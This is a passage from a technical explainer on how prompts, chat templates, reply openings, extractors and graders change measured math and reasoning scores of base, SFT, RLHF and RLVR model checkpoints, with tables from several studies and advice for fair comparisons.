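The difference in sampling was there with and without the examples, so it doesn't explain why they closed the gap. But it may have hidden any benefit to the larger base models, because most of them already scored above 96% without examples and could hardly improve. Most of the change came from the tuned models, the five largest of which gained between 26 and 33 points with examples.

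The study gives good evidence that the number of examples can determine which model scores higher, but little evidence that tuning damaged reasoning. It gives no evidence about RLHF in particular, because "instruction-tuned" covers SFT and everything after it. Munjal and colleagues say they didn't separate these stages and leave identical sampling to future work. They also found that the gaps on MATH-500 depended on the grader. Some of the numbers may be copying errors, since two base models from different developers have identical scores in six of the seven categories of a medical calculation test.

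A fairer version would let both models choose their answer format freely and compare single replies, averaged over many samples. If the tuned models still fell 30 points behind without examples, that would be surprising and important.

### Tests written for chat models

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, compared two ways of prompting 12 tuned models on DeepMind Mathematics, which has 56 categories of math question. The "base-adapted" prompt gave solved examples, as testers do for base models. The "chat" prompt asked for reasoning and explained how to write the answer. It had no solved examples, only three sample answers per category to show the format. These are some of the results:

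| Model | Base-adapted prompt | Chat prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 21.2 | 54.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 18.0 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, after SimPO | 19.3 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 20.0 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 2 8B | 21.7 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 2 8B, after DPO | 18.6 | 14.5 |

Tulu 2 8B had the highest score of all 12 models with the base-adapted prompt, half a point above Qwen, but was 41 points behind Qwen with the chat prompt. Eight of the models did better with the chat prompt and four did worse, so prompts written for chat models don't suit all of them.

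The table includes two models before and after preference training, the comparison relevant to RLHF. DPO lowered Tulu 2's score by 3.1 points with the base-adapted prompt and raised it by 0.9 with the chat prompt. SimPO, a method similar to DPO, raised Gemma's score by 1.3 points with the base-adapted prompt and lowered it by 0.6 with the chat prompt. These differences are small, and the smallest could easily be noise, but for both models the prompt determined whether preference training appeared to raise or lower the score.

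The comparison can't show that the solved examples caused the difference, because the two prompts also differ in how they ask for reasoning and explain the format. Lambert and colleagues also refined the chat prompt and its extractor by reading replies from the models they were testing, which may have given that prompt an advantage. The effect also doesn't hold on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, switching from five examples to none changed each model's score by at most 3.2 points.

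Scores are hard to compare when both the test and the prompt change, as they do in the Tülu 3 results. DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 31.5% to 42.0% on MATH, where the prompt had four worked examples, but only from 32.3% to 33.0% on DeepMind Mathematics, with the chat prompt. The team had used MATH to guide development and held out DeepMind Mathematics, so the larger gain could reflect the examples, the choice of test, or development decisions that happened to favor MATH.

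Lambert and colleagues preferred the chat prompts because people rarely show a chatbot solved problems before asking it something, but they kept eight examples for GSM8K and four for MATH in their main tests. Lambert says that by early 2025 everyone was testing without examples. Older and newer papers may therefore report GSM8K scores from different prompts. The same problem can arise within one paper if researchers test the base model with examples, as is customary, and the chat model without them.

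### How the reply begins

A tester can also get a base model to reason by writing the first few tokens of its reply. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, tried this with Olmo-3-7B. One of their problems says that 834 students, two-thirds of a school, take music, and asks how many students the school has. When the reply began with "Answer", the model gave 1002, which is wrong, and stopped after five tokens. When it began with a period, a blank line and "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of reasoning and reached the right answer, 1251. (The period completes the last sentence of the prompt.)

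The probability of any reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest, given that opening:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c is the opening of the reply, and y is the rest of the reply. A model may reason well after a good opening but score badly because it rarely produces one. Training can then raise the score just by making the good opening more common.

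Wang and colleagues took each model's 20 most probable openings on 30 practice problems and sampled 16 replies to each problem after every opening. They kept the opening whose replies agreed most often on the final answer, a method that doesn't require an answer key. For Olmo, it found an opening within about a point of the best of 500. For Qwen3-14B, the chosen opening was "Alright,". They then used each model's chosen opening on every question and compared the results with a version of that model after RLVR. Scores are for single replies, averaged over 32 samples per question.

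| Model and test | Base | Base with opening supplied | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | about 87% |
| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86.3% | 82.6% | 88.7% |

In an ordinary test, RL seems to add 33 points to Olmo's MATH-500 accuracy. When the versions from before and after RL both get the supplied opening, the RL version is 2.6 points behind. On GSM8K, the same change takes the RL version from 15.4 points ahead to 21.9 points behind. The RL version still solved 97% of the GSM8K questions in at least one of 16 attempts, so the deficit does not mean it lost ability.

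RL mainly changed the start of the reply, raising the probability of Olmo's good opening from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the base and RL versions made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

The opening also made Olmo's replies longer, from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700 on average, but length doesn't explain the gain. Random pairs of opening tokens also lengthened replies, but accuracy stayed between 27% and 42%. With replies cut to the same length, the good opening already gave higher accuracy at 1,000 tokens.

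The effect comes from the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in the later part of Olmo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model, starting the reply with "Chicken" raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 2.4% to 37.2%. In another version, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Asking that model to "Think duck duck goose" gave 17%, compared with 15% for "Think step by step". A request for reasoning therefore works partly because of the model's training data, and a phrase that works well on one checkpoint may help less on another with different training.

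Recent base models may not need solved examples either. Wang and colleagues tested several on MATH-500 with a plain request for step-by-step reasoning, and with a standard prompt containing four worked solutions:

| Base model | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 18.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 19.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.3% | 53.3% |
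| Olmo-3-32B | 69.8% | 44.4% |

The usual advice to give base models examples suits Llama, because without them the extractor could find no answer in 94% of its replies. But following that advice would lower Olmo-3-32B's score by 25 points and make any later training look that much better. One possible reason is that the short sample solutions encourage short replies. Qwen2.5-Math's replies averaged 812 tokens without examples and 444 with them. The two prompts also ask for the answer in different forms, so the examples may not account for all of the difference.

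These experiments applied RLVR, not RLHF, and started directly from base models. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen's math opening lowered its HumanEval score. The effect was also much smaller in a finished chat model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where the good opening raised the MATH-500 score from 92.1% to 93.7%. If an SFT model already starts its solutions well, RLHF would gain little in this way. RLHF could still do some harm if it taught the model to open with a short, confident answer, but that is a guess these experiments didn't test.

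### What to run

To find out whether RLHF changed mathematical ability, a tester should run the SFT and RLHF models on all four prompts, with the same questions, sampling settings and answer extractor. The solved examples should come from practice data, and repeating the test with a second set of examples is worthwhile in case the first happens to suit one model. The tester should publish the difference between the models for each prompt, because an average could hide a gain under one prompt and a loss under another.

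If one of the models is a base model, starting each model's reply with a good opening is a useful extra check. As with prompts, the search for an opening has to be equally thorough for both models. If the accuracy gap disappears with these openings, the training probably changed how often the model begins to reason more than how well it reasons.

For programming tests, it is more useful to compare asking for code straight away with asking the model to plan first. A HumanEval prompt makes the task clear even to a base model, and Lambert and colleagues used it with no examples and no request for reasoning. On MBPP, the tester should keep the three test cases in each prompt the same in every condition, since they show the required function name.

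The clearest warning is a difference in accuracy that changes sign with the number of examples, as it did for the three Qwen3 models and for Tulu 2. The tester should then read replies to questions that a model solved under one prompt and missed under another. If the missed replies contain the right answer, the extractor failed to pick it up. If they contain a number with no working, the prompt stopped the model from reasoning. If the model reasoned at length and made a mistake, the examples may really have affected its mathematics. In that last case, it is fair to report that RLHF lowered accuracy with eight examples and raised it with none, but not that RLHF made the model worse at mathematics.

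## Chat templates

A tester has to decide whether to send each prompt as plain text or inside a chat template. Chat models learn to answer inside a template and most base models don't, so the choice can favor either checkpoint. Some templates also change the model's instructions by inserting a message that the tester didn't write.

### One question in two forms

As plain text, a prompt for the question about Janet's eggs might look like this:

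```
Question: Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes
with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make a day?
Answer:
```

The model continues the text after "Answer:". Inside a typical chat template, it reads the following pieces, in this order:

| What the model reads | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A beginning-of-text token | The template or the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens |
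| A marker that opens the system message, the words "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}", and a closing marker | The template's default, unless the tester supplies another message |
| A marker that opens the user's message, the question, and a closing marker | The tester's question, wrapped by the template |
| A marker that opens the model's reply | The template, if the tester asks for it |

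This system message is from the Qwen-Math template, one of three prompt formats that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares. Other model families use different markers and default messages, and some have no beginning-of-text token. A chat model ends its reply with an end-of-turn token, and the software stops generating there. A base model has mostly learned to write an end-of-text token at the end of a document.

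During chat training, every reply the model learned from came after the template's markers. Without them, the model may still answer as usual, or it may continue the text as a base model would. A base model tested with the template has learned almost nothing about what should follow the markers if they never appeared in its pretraining text. In both cases the tester is using a kind of input the model didn't train on, so a low score may be weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

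### Base models inside a template

Liu and colleagues gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the "R1 template" than with no template. This template explains in ordinary English that a user asks a question and an assistant reasons before answering, so a model can use it without having learned any chat markers. But the Qwen2.5 models answered every question even without a template.

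The team then measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five math benchmarks, with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens:

| Model and prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, four solved examples | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 1.5B, R1 template | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 1.5B, Qwen-Math template | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 | 24.2 |
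| 1.5B, no template | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 | 33.1 |
| 7B, four solved examples | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 |
| 7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 7B, Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 7B, no template | about 20 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 |

(The paper prints the last AIME score as 0.2, but the row's average is only right if the score is about 20.)

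Liu and colleagues describe an improvement of about 60% from using no template. That is the relative gain over prompting with four solved examples, where the 7B model averages 23.8%. With the bare question it averages 38.2%, which is 14.4 points higher. Compared with the Qwen-Math template, the relative improvement is 44% for the 7B model and 37% for the smaller one.

The 7B model solved 69.0% of MATH-500 with no template, 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template, and none with the R1 template. Its weights were the same each time, so a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the zero. The 50.6% is close to the 49.4% baseline from which Shao and colleagues measured gains from spurious rewards.

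Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, plain text would be the format closest to their training data, and the models would already resemble SFT models. Another possible explanation is that bare text might make the models more likely to reproduce the memorized benchmark problems discussed earlier.

The team also trained the 1.5B model with a form of RLVR, using each of the three formats. With a suitable set of training questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%. Subtracting the untrained model's averages in the table gives very different gains:

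| Format | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | about 40% | about 32 points |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | about 40% | about 16 points |
| No template | 33.1% | about 40% | about 7 points |

A paper that used only the R1 template could report more than four times the gain of one that used no template, even though their final models were equally accurate. Most of the larger gain would be recovery from a format that didn't suit the base model. When the model was trained with the R1 template on a narrow set of questions, the recovery was incomplete and the final accuracy was lower.

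With the Qwen-Math template, the best training set was GSM8K, whose grade-school problems nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Liu and colleagues think the training reinforced correct reasoning that the model could already do, and it probably didn't teach the model competition mathematics. Removing the template restores the score without any training, so "destroys" is too strong a word for their claim that applying a template destroys ability before RL rebuilds it.

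Like the low starting scores discussed earlier, this kind of false gain is mainly a risk when the "before" model is a base model, because SFT usually teaches a model to answer prompts in the chat template.

### Chat models without their template

It would be natural to expect a chat model to do best inside its own template. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found the reverse for all six models they tested. Their paper is mainly about skipping and repeating a model's layers, but they first had to choose a prompt. They kept the wording the same, with and without the template, on 200 questions drawn from GSM8K and MATH:

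| Model | Change with template (points) | No template | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −39.0 | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.0 | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | −15.5 | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −7.5 | 44.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −2.0 | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 | 34.0% | 33.5% |

All six models are instruction-tuned, though some of their names don't show it. So the experiment doesn't show that templates hurt base models, and it doesn't compare any model before and after preference training. The two smallest drops are one question and four questions, too few to mean much. But the three largest are far too big to be chance, so always using the template doesn't give every chat model its best score.

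These results are weak evidence for the opposite rule because the test was unusual. The prompt told the model to output only a boxed answer, and the harness cut every reply off after 50 tokens. A chat model that starts explaining its solution will often hit that limit before it gives the boxed answer. Westerhoff and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often did this even without the template, and the template may have made it explain more. A score of 1.0% on mostly easy and medium questions is more likely to come from missing answers than from wrong ones.

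A longer limit can reverse the effect. Using a prompt with no solved example, Westerhoff and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on ASDiv, a set of 2,305 arithmetic word problems:

| Token limit | No template | Template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 40.1% | +39.7 |
| 512 | 89.8% | 83.3% | −6.5 |

At 50 tokens, the template raised the score because it got the model to answer before the cutoff. At 512 tokens, the model had room to reason without the template and scored somewhat higher without it. The pattern was the same on a second set of arithmetic problems, where the template raised the score by 35.7 points at 50 tokens and lowered it by 6.3 at 512. So a chat model can do slightly better without its template even when the token limit isn't a serious problem, at least for this model and prompt.

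### Solved examples in one message or several

With a template, a tester can put all the solved examples into one user message, followed by the real question, or present each example question as a user message and its solution as an earlier reply from the model. The second arrangement gives the model a strong cue to continue in the required format, because it appears to have already answered several questions that way.

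In the 200-question test, Westerhoff and colleagues packed one trivial example, "What is 1+1?", into the same message as the real question. In a larger test on 10,000 questions, they also tried presenting it as an earlier exchange:

| Model | No template | Template, example as an earlier exchange | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 19.3% | 13.2% | −6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6% | 21.6% | −1.0 |
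| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0% | 35.0% | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7% | 30.0% | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.8% | 51.4% | +16.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.2% | 18.8% | −0.4 |

The template's 39-point loss for Qwen3-32B becomes a gain of nearly 17 points, and Llama's 18-point loss almost disappears. Missing boxes explain much of the change for Qwen3-32B. Without the template, 38.6% of its replies lacked a box, compared with 0.2% here. The two columns also differ in instruction wording and grading software, so the arrangement of the example may not be the only cause. Still, testers have good reason to report where they placed the examples as well as how many they used.

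### Which template for which checkpoint

Omitting the chat template for both checkpoints keeps their inputs identical and suits many base models. But preference training uses the template, so if RLHF made the model's solutions worse mainly in chat, a plain-text test could miss a loss that users would notice.

The main test of an SFT model and the same model after RLHF naturally uses the template both were trained with. The tester should load one copy of it for both models, because developers sometimes change the template between releases. A base model wasn't trained with the template, and Liu and colleagues' results show that applying one to it can create a large false gain.

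The remaining option is to give each model its own format, such as plain text for the base model and the chat template for the chat model. This is often the fairest way to compare what the two can do, but the formats should differ only where they have to. If the chat version includes instructions to reason step by step and box the answer, the plain-text version should include them too. To choose the base model's format, the tester can try plain text, an ordinary-English description of a conversation, and the chat template on practice questions.

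Testing the SFT and RLHF checkpoints both with and without the template is useful for evaluating a claim about RLHF. The four scores give the interaction defined earlier. If RLHF lowers accuracy by five points in both formats, the template probably isn't the cause. If accuracy drops only with the template, the drop may still be real. The tester then has to read the replies to see whether the mathematics or the form of the answer changed.

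### Settings in lm-evaluation-harness

Many published scores come from lm-evaluation-harness, a program maintained by the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* and EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* describe the settings that matter here:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--apply_chat_template` | Wraps each prompt in the model's template. Without this option, the prompt is plain text. |
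| `--fewshot_as_multiturn` | Presents solved examples as earlier exchanges. It turns on automatically with the template, and `false` turns it off. |
| `--system_instruction` | Adds a system message of the tester's choice. |
| `gen_prefix` | Supplies the first words of the reply, after the marker that opens it. Without a template, the words go at the end of the prompt. |
| `--write_out` | Prints the first few prompts. |
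| `--log_samples` | Saves every input and reply. |

Turning on the template therefore also rearranges the examples. To measure the template's effect alone, a tester has to set `--fewshot_as_multiturn` to `false`, which keeps the examples together. With the template on, the harness also drops the space it normally puts between the prompt and the answer, which matters mostly for multiple-choice tests.

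`gen_prefix` can start the model's reply with an opening such as "Okay", as Wang and colleagues did with base models. The opening must come after the marker for the reply, and no closing marker can follow it, or the model will treat the reply as finished. The `continue_final_message` option, described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, removes the closing marker for this purpose.

Scores can also depend on the version of the harness. EleutherAI added chat templates in version 0.4.3, so a GSM8K score from an earlier version probably comes from plain-text prompts unless the tester wrote the template by hand. Version 0.4.6 changed how the harness joins prompts and answers inside a template, and *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues) lists this change as incompatible with earlier behavior. Version 0.4.10 included a similar fix to one of the GSM8K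 tasks. The model can therefore receive different text in two papers that name the same benchmark and harness.

If a chat model scores lower than expected, EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* advises checking that the chat template is on and is the right one. This is good advice, but a tester who checks only disappointing chat scores will fix faults that lower the chat model's score and miss those that lower the pre-RLHF model's score. Both checkpoints therefore need the same template checks, whatever their scores.

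### Faults that cause no error message

A model given a faulty template usually still replies, so the only symptom may be a different score. The most useful check is to print the exact token IDs that enter each checkpoint for one question, with the text each ID stands for, and compare the two printouts line by line. Printing the prompt as text with `--write_out` is a good start, but the tokenizer may add tokens after the harness assembles that text.

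A prompt can end up with two beginning-of-text tokens if the chat template writes one and the tokenizer then adds another. A Hugging Face user reported this problem in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warn in the code repository for *SimPO*, their preference-training method, that the updated Llama 3 tokenizer sometimes adds the second token with vLLM, a program for running models, and that this can affect evaluation results. They don't give the size of the effect.

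The Llama 3 models released with SimPO use the older tokenizer. Comparing one of them with a copy of Meta's original model that has the updated tokenizer could therefore give a second beginning-of-text token to the "before" model only. This possibility should be ruled out when examining the GSM8K drops reported after SimPO. To check, the tester can print the input sequence, which should start with exactly one beginning-of-text token. If there are two, turning off the tokenizer's option to add special tokens should remove the extra one. The token can also be missing, as it was from one published template until Matt added it in *Add BOS token to template*.

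A default system message is easy to overlook because the tester never typed it. If the message asks for a boxed answer and the extractor looks for a box, a model tested with the template has an advantage over one tested without it. In the six-model experiment, turning on the template also added a system message for three of the models, so the markers may not account for the whole drop in their scores. Testers can avoid this confound by printing the prompt to check the system message, then explicitly setting the same message for both checkpoints. Putting the answer format in the user's message as well keeps the request in the prompt when the template changes.

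The software must also stop generating at the token that ends a reply. *eos and generate stopping*, from the documentation of the machine-learning toolkit Forgather, lists three stop tokens for Llama 3's chat models and two for Qwen 3's. One of the Qwen tokens, 151645, ends a chat reply. The other, 151643, is also the end-of-text token of the small Qwen2.5 base model in *Gotchas in Tokenizer Behavior Every Developer Should Know*. If a tester reuses the base model's stop setting for a chat model, generation will run past 151645. The model may then write another question and answer it, and an extractor that takes the last number will read the wrong answer.

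With Hugging Face's software, `print(model.generation_config.eos_token_id)` shows which tokens will stop generation. These should include the closing marker that the template puts after each model reply. The tester should then print the last few tokens of about 20 replies from each checkpoint, including the special tokens that software normally hides. If a reply contains the closing marker and then continues, the stop setting is wrong.

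## Reading and grading mathematical answers

People write extractors and graders for a certain style of reply, and the rules can fail when training changes that style.

### Where extractors look

Most extractors for mathematics look in one of four places: the last LaTeX box, the marker "####", a line that starts with "Answer:", or the last number anywhere in the text. These rules can find four different answers in the same reply. Here is an invented reply to the question about Janet's eggs, with numbered headings of the kind that chat models often write:

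```
#### 1. Eggs left to sell
16 - 3 - 4 = \boxed{9}
#### 2. Daily income
9 * 2 = 18
Answer: 18
Over 7 days, that comes to $126.
```

Lyu copied the rules of nine extractors from public code. Four of them would read this reply as follows:

| Rule | Where it comes from | Answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Last box | The MATH benchmark's own code | 9 |
| First "####" followed by a number | lm-evaluation-harness, strict GSM8K | 1 |
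| First "Answer:" line | simple-evals, from OpenAI | 18 |
| Last number | lm-evaluation-harness, flexible GSM8K | 126 |

Only the "Answer:" rule finds the right number. The strict GSM8K rule fails because four hash signs also mark a heading in Markdown, which chat models use for formatting. A model that learned to use numbered headings in preference training could fail this test even if all its arithmetic is correct.

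Some extractors try several rules in order. The one the Qwen team published with Qwen2.5-Math looks first for a box, then for "the answer is", and takes the last number only if it finds neither. It would return 9 here.

Extractors also differ in what they return when they find no answer. Most return an empty result or a word such as "[invalid]", which the grader marks wrong. The extractor from Open-Reasoner-Zero, an RLVR project, returns the whole reply. Lyu graded multiple-choice answers by their first character, so a reply that opened with the word "Answer" counted as choosing option A. The base models received credit for accidental matches like this on 7.0% of questions, and the RL models on 4.6%.

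A reply can also contain two final answers. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from DAPO-32B, an RLVR model whose training problems all had whole-number answers. On a multiple-choice question about a planet that starts to spin faster, the model wrote the correct "Answer: C" and then ended with "Answer: 3". On a MATH-500 problem, it worked out the correct fraction, 3/56, and then gave a whole number as its final answer.

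Hu and colleagues suspect that this habit is why the model scores 68.0% on MATH-500, below its base model's 70.1%. They had already adapted the extractor to this model's "Answer:" line, so a missing box can't be the reason. Extracting the first answer would raise the score but hide a real fault, because a user can't tell which of the two answers to believe.

### How graders compare answers

The simplest grader checks whether two pieces of text are identical. This nearly works for GSM8K, where the grader only has to ignore things like dollar signs, commas and a final full stop. MATH is harder to grade because 1/2, 0.5 and `\frac{1}{2}` are the same number, and x(x + 1) is the same expression as x² + x. A grader can put both answers into a standard form, and it can also check whether their difference simplifies to zero. The second method can accept wrong answers. If a question asks the model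 to factor x² + x, a model that just repeats the expression will pass, because x² + x equals the correct answer, x(x + 1).

Munjal and colleagues scored MATH-500 replies with a standard MATH grader and with Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face. When they checked examples by hand, they found mistakes in both. Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` because the reference answer was `\frac{1}{4}`, although the two commands differ only in the size of the fraction. Both graders rejected "C" where the reference answer was "(C)".

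The table shows the pass@20 scores for the same eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models as before.

| Model | Standard grader: base | Tuned | Gap | Math-Verify: base | Tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0% | 78.0% | +3.0 | 73.8% | 79.0% | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0% | 86.2% | +14.2 | 70.2% | 81.8% | +11.6 |
| Llama-3B | 29.0% | 67.2% | +38.2 | 33.6% | 64.2% | +30.6 |
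| Qwen3-8B | 85.8% | 73.4% | −12.4 | 83.0% | 83.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8% | 78.0% | −10.8 | 85.2% | 84.4% | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6% | 59.8% | +7.2 | 53.2% | 56.8% | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8% | 95.2% | +5.4 | 86.0% | 89.4% | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8% | 94.2% | +0.4 | 89.0% | 88.6% | −0.4 |

With the standard grader, Qwen3-14B seems to lose 10.8 points from tuning. Math-Verify scores the tuned model 6.4 points higher and the base model 3.6 points lower, which reduces the loss to 0.8 points. Qwen3-8B's loss of 12.4 points disappears. SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B show large gains with both graders. Kimi-K2's gap changes sign, but it is only two questions out of 500 with either grader.

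Math-Verify gave lower scores to both versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, so it isn't simply the more lenient of the two graders. The table therefore shows that the choice of grader matters, but not which grader is right. The different ways of collecting answers from the base and tuned models, described earlier, could also have affected the format the graders received.

The choice of grader can also change how much a model's score drops on a harder test. Math-Perturb Hard contains 279 problems altered so that a memorized method no longer works. The tuned Qwen3-14B scored 38.2 points lower on it than on MATH-500 with the standard grader, but 16.3 points lower with Math-Verify. Switching to Math-Verify therefore removes more than half of the drop, which matters because Munjal and colleagues treat such drops as evidence of poor generalization.

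### Splitting a score into reading and correctness

The quickest way to check for a reading problem is to look at the extraction rate, the share of replies in which the extractor finds any answer. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write a score as the product of two numbers:

accuracy = extraction rate × accuracy among the replies that were read

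Suppose a tester measures one model before and after RLHF and gets these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rate | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy among read replies | 72% | 71.4% |
| Reported accuracy | 68.4% | 50.0% |

The score has fallen by 18.4 points. To split the fall into two parts, the tester multiplies the change in each number by the average of the other:

reading: (95% − 70%) × (72% + 71.4%) / 2 ≈ 17.9 points

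correctness: (72% − 71.4%) × (95% + 70%) / 2 ≈ 0.5 points

Almost all of the fall in measured accuracy comes from replies that the extractor couldn't read. Whether RLHF made the model worse at mathematics depends on how many of those replies are right. If they are right as often as the others, true accuracy fell from 72% to 71.4%. If the model mostly fails to state a clear answer when the question is hard, perhaps only 20% of the unread replies are right, and true accuracy would have fallen from 69.4% to 56.0%. For this reason, Chang and colleagues call the formula descriptive, not causal.

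Lyu found a real case like the invented one. In a small trial, Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 multiple-choice questions before and after RLVR, and its score fell by 19 points. The extractor found an answer in 80 of the base model's replies but only 53 of the RL model's. Among these replies, the base model was right 73.8% of the time and the RL model 75.5%. By the method above, the drop in extracted answers accounts for a loss of about 20 points, and the change in accuracy for a gain of about one. Lyu concludes that the model hadn't lost ability. This is likely, but it assumes that the RL model's 47 unread replies were correct about as often as the rest.

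A low extraction rate can also reflect a real failure by the model. In another trial, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 12.4 points from RLVR on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Most of the gain came from the extraction rate, which rose from 54.8% to 75.8%, while accuracy among replies with an extracted answer rose only from 55.8% to 56.7%. Lyu attributes the low initial rate to the base model often not stating a recognizable answer, perhaps in some cases because it ran into the 1,024-token limit. A user who wanted an answer would therefore see a real improvement.

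### Scoring the same replies twice

A tester who has saved the replies can run a second extractor over them, without having to guess what the unread ones contain. This is the method of Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box*, which uses four quantities:

- The *reported gain* is the rise in accuracy from the base model to the RL model according to an extractor copied from public test software.
- The *fixed-extractor gain* is the rise according to one extractor that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.
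- The *format gain* is the reported gain minus the fixed-extractor gain.
- The *format share* is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

Lyu gave 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, to Qwen2.5-7B and to a version trained with RLVR. On a question about a runner's speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." and the RL model put B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes counted just the RL model's answer. Over all 500 questions, the gain from RL was 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed extractor. The 20.8-point difference is the format gain, which makes up 68% of the larger figure.

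The main result combines four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and its RLVR version from the SimpleRL project, on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The format share was 82% (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%). Where the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of the base models' replies contained a box, compared with 66.9% of the RL models'. Replies cut off by the token limit don't explain this difference, which was wider on questions where neither model reached the limit.

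Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. To check this, two Claude models read 2,720 of the replies and reported which option each reply settled on, and a third resolved their disagreements. They were not shown the correct answers or told which model had written each reply. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the replies in which it found an answer. In about a tenth of all replies, they found an answer where the extractor had found none, and these answers were right more often for the RL models.

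The readers' results on the ARC-Challenge example suggest that even the 9.8-point gain was too high. The readers judged both models 90% accurate on a sample of 80 questions. The fixed extractor had missed answers that the base model wrote out in full on their own line, such as "B)" followed by the text of the option.

Other extractors gave very different results on the same 500 pairs of replies. Two that read only boxed answers showed a gain of 30.6 points, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor showed a gain of 1.0, and the simple-evals extractor showed a loss of 1.8. Across the combinations of models, tests and prompts that Lyu tried, the median difference between the highest and lowest gains was 15 points.

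The 82% doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen2.5-32B and the version trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already used a box in 99.2% of its replies when the prompt asked for one, and the RL model used one in only 14.8% when the prompt didn't ask. Training had changed where the model put its answer much less than in the 7B pairs, but a single pair can't show whether the reason was the model's size, its base model or the training method.

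The 82% also applies only to multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, so nobody should subtract it from a reported gain on GSM8K or MATH. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both the base and RL models used a box in at least 96% of the replies that the fixed extractor could read. These are the average gains for three of the Qwen pairs on those two tests:

| Extractor | Comparisons | Reported gain | Fixed-extractor gain |
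|---|---|---|---|
| MATH code, last box | 8 | 9.7 points | 9.6 points |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, last box | 8 | 9.7 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math, box first and last number as a fallback | 8 | 7.6 points | 9.6 points |
| lm-evaluation-harness, last number | 4 | 9.1 points | 11.9 points |
| verl (an RL training library), last number | 7 | 7.3 points | 9.9 points |

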